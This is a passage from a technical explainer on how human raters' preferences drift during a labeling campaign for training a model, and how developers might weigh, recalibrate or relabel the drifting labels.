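The method also requires a good choice of $\gamma$. Son and colleagues set it from a known limit on the total drift in their theory, and from the date of the switch in some experiments. In practice, a developer would have to estimate either one. Allowing for drift slows learning. Under their guarantee, halving the error can take 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual guarantee for stable preferences.

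The larger problem is that discounting treats the latest preferences as the right ones. That makes sense if the public's opinions have changed and the model should reflect them, but it does harm if the raters have picked up a bad habit. The table applies several weightings to the worked example, in a ten-week campaign with drift after week 5 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

| Weighting | Pooled preference | Bonus | Share of answers with encouragement |
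|---|---|---|---|
| Early labels only | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Late labels count a quarter | 52% | 0.08 | 36% |
| All labels count equally | 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| Weight falls 20% for each week of age | 57.5% | 0.30 | 84% |
| Late labels only | 60% | 0.41 | 94% |

If the early standard was right, discounting old labels takes the model further from it than doing nothing would.

### Deciding which standard to restore

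The main objection to recalibration is that it may undo what raters have learned. The reference labels on anchor items reflect the judgment of people who labeled them before the campaign began, and raters who have since read thousands of outputs may know better. For example, they may have learned that a model's confident citations are often invented, and started rejecting answers that the reference labels favor. Recalibrating them would teach them to trust the citations again. Criteria drift is a milder case, since grading can reveal that a rule was ambiguous.

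The campaign's labels reflect both the earlier and later standards, so a developer needs judges from outside the campaign to decide which is better. The best judges are experts who haven't spent weeks reading the model's outputs. They should have enough time to check facts and shouldn't know which label came first. They should judge all the repeated pairs or a random sample of them, not just the pairs whose labels changed, because many of those changed by chance.

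Suppose the raters chose the longer output on 50% of these pairs in week 1 and on 60% in week 10. If the experts choose it on 52%, the early standard is probably closer to what the developer wants. If they choose it on 59%, the raters have probably learned something. With a single expert label on each of 200 pairs, the panel's figure would fall on the wrong side of the 55% midpoint roughly one time in 13, even if the experts clearly sided with one standard, so a developer with much at stake should use more pairs.

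Raters' written reasons can help when the numbers are close. If a rater now rejects an output because it cites a study that doesn't exist, anyone can check whether the study exists. If the rater rejects it because the tone feels cold, the developer has to decide how much tone should count and put that in the guidelines.

The table pairs each finding with a remedy for future labels and one for the labels already collected.

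| Finding | Future labels | Labels already collected |
|---|---|---|
| Raters get worse during the day and recover by morning | Shorter sessions and more breaks | Drop or relabel the worst hours |
| One rater has moved away from the experts | Feedback, then other work if that fails | Relabel or down-weight that rater's late labels |
| The whole pool has moved away from the experts | Recalibrate everyone on pairs with trade-offs | Relabel late pairs that differ in the feature, or adjust for the shift |
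| The whole pool has moved toward the experts | Update the guidelines and the anchors' reference labels | Relabel early pairs, or discount them |
| The experts disagree among themselves | Decide what the guidelines should say | Train separate models on early and late labels and compare their outputs |

Comparing two models is also a good first step when relabeling looks expensive. If the models behave almost identically, the drift may not be worth correcting. If one model ends 20% of its answers with encouragement and the other ends 94% that way, the developer has to choose between those behaviors, and users can help by comparing the models.
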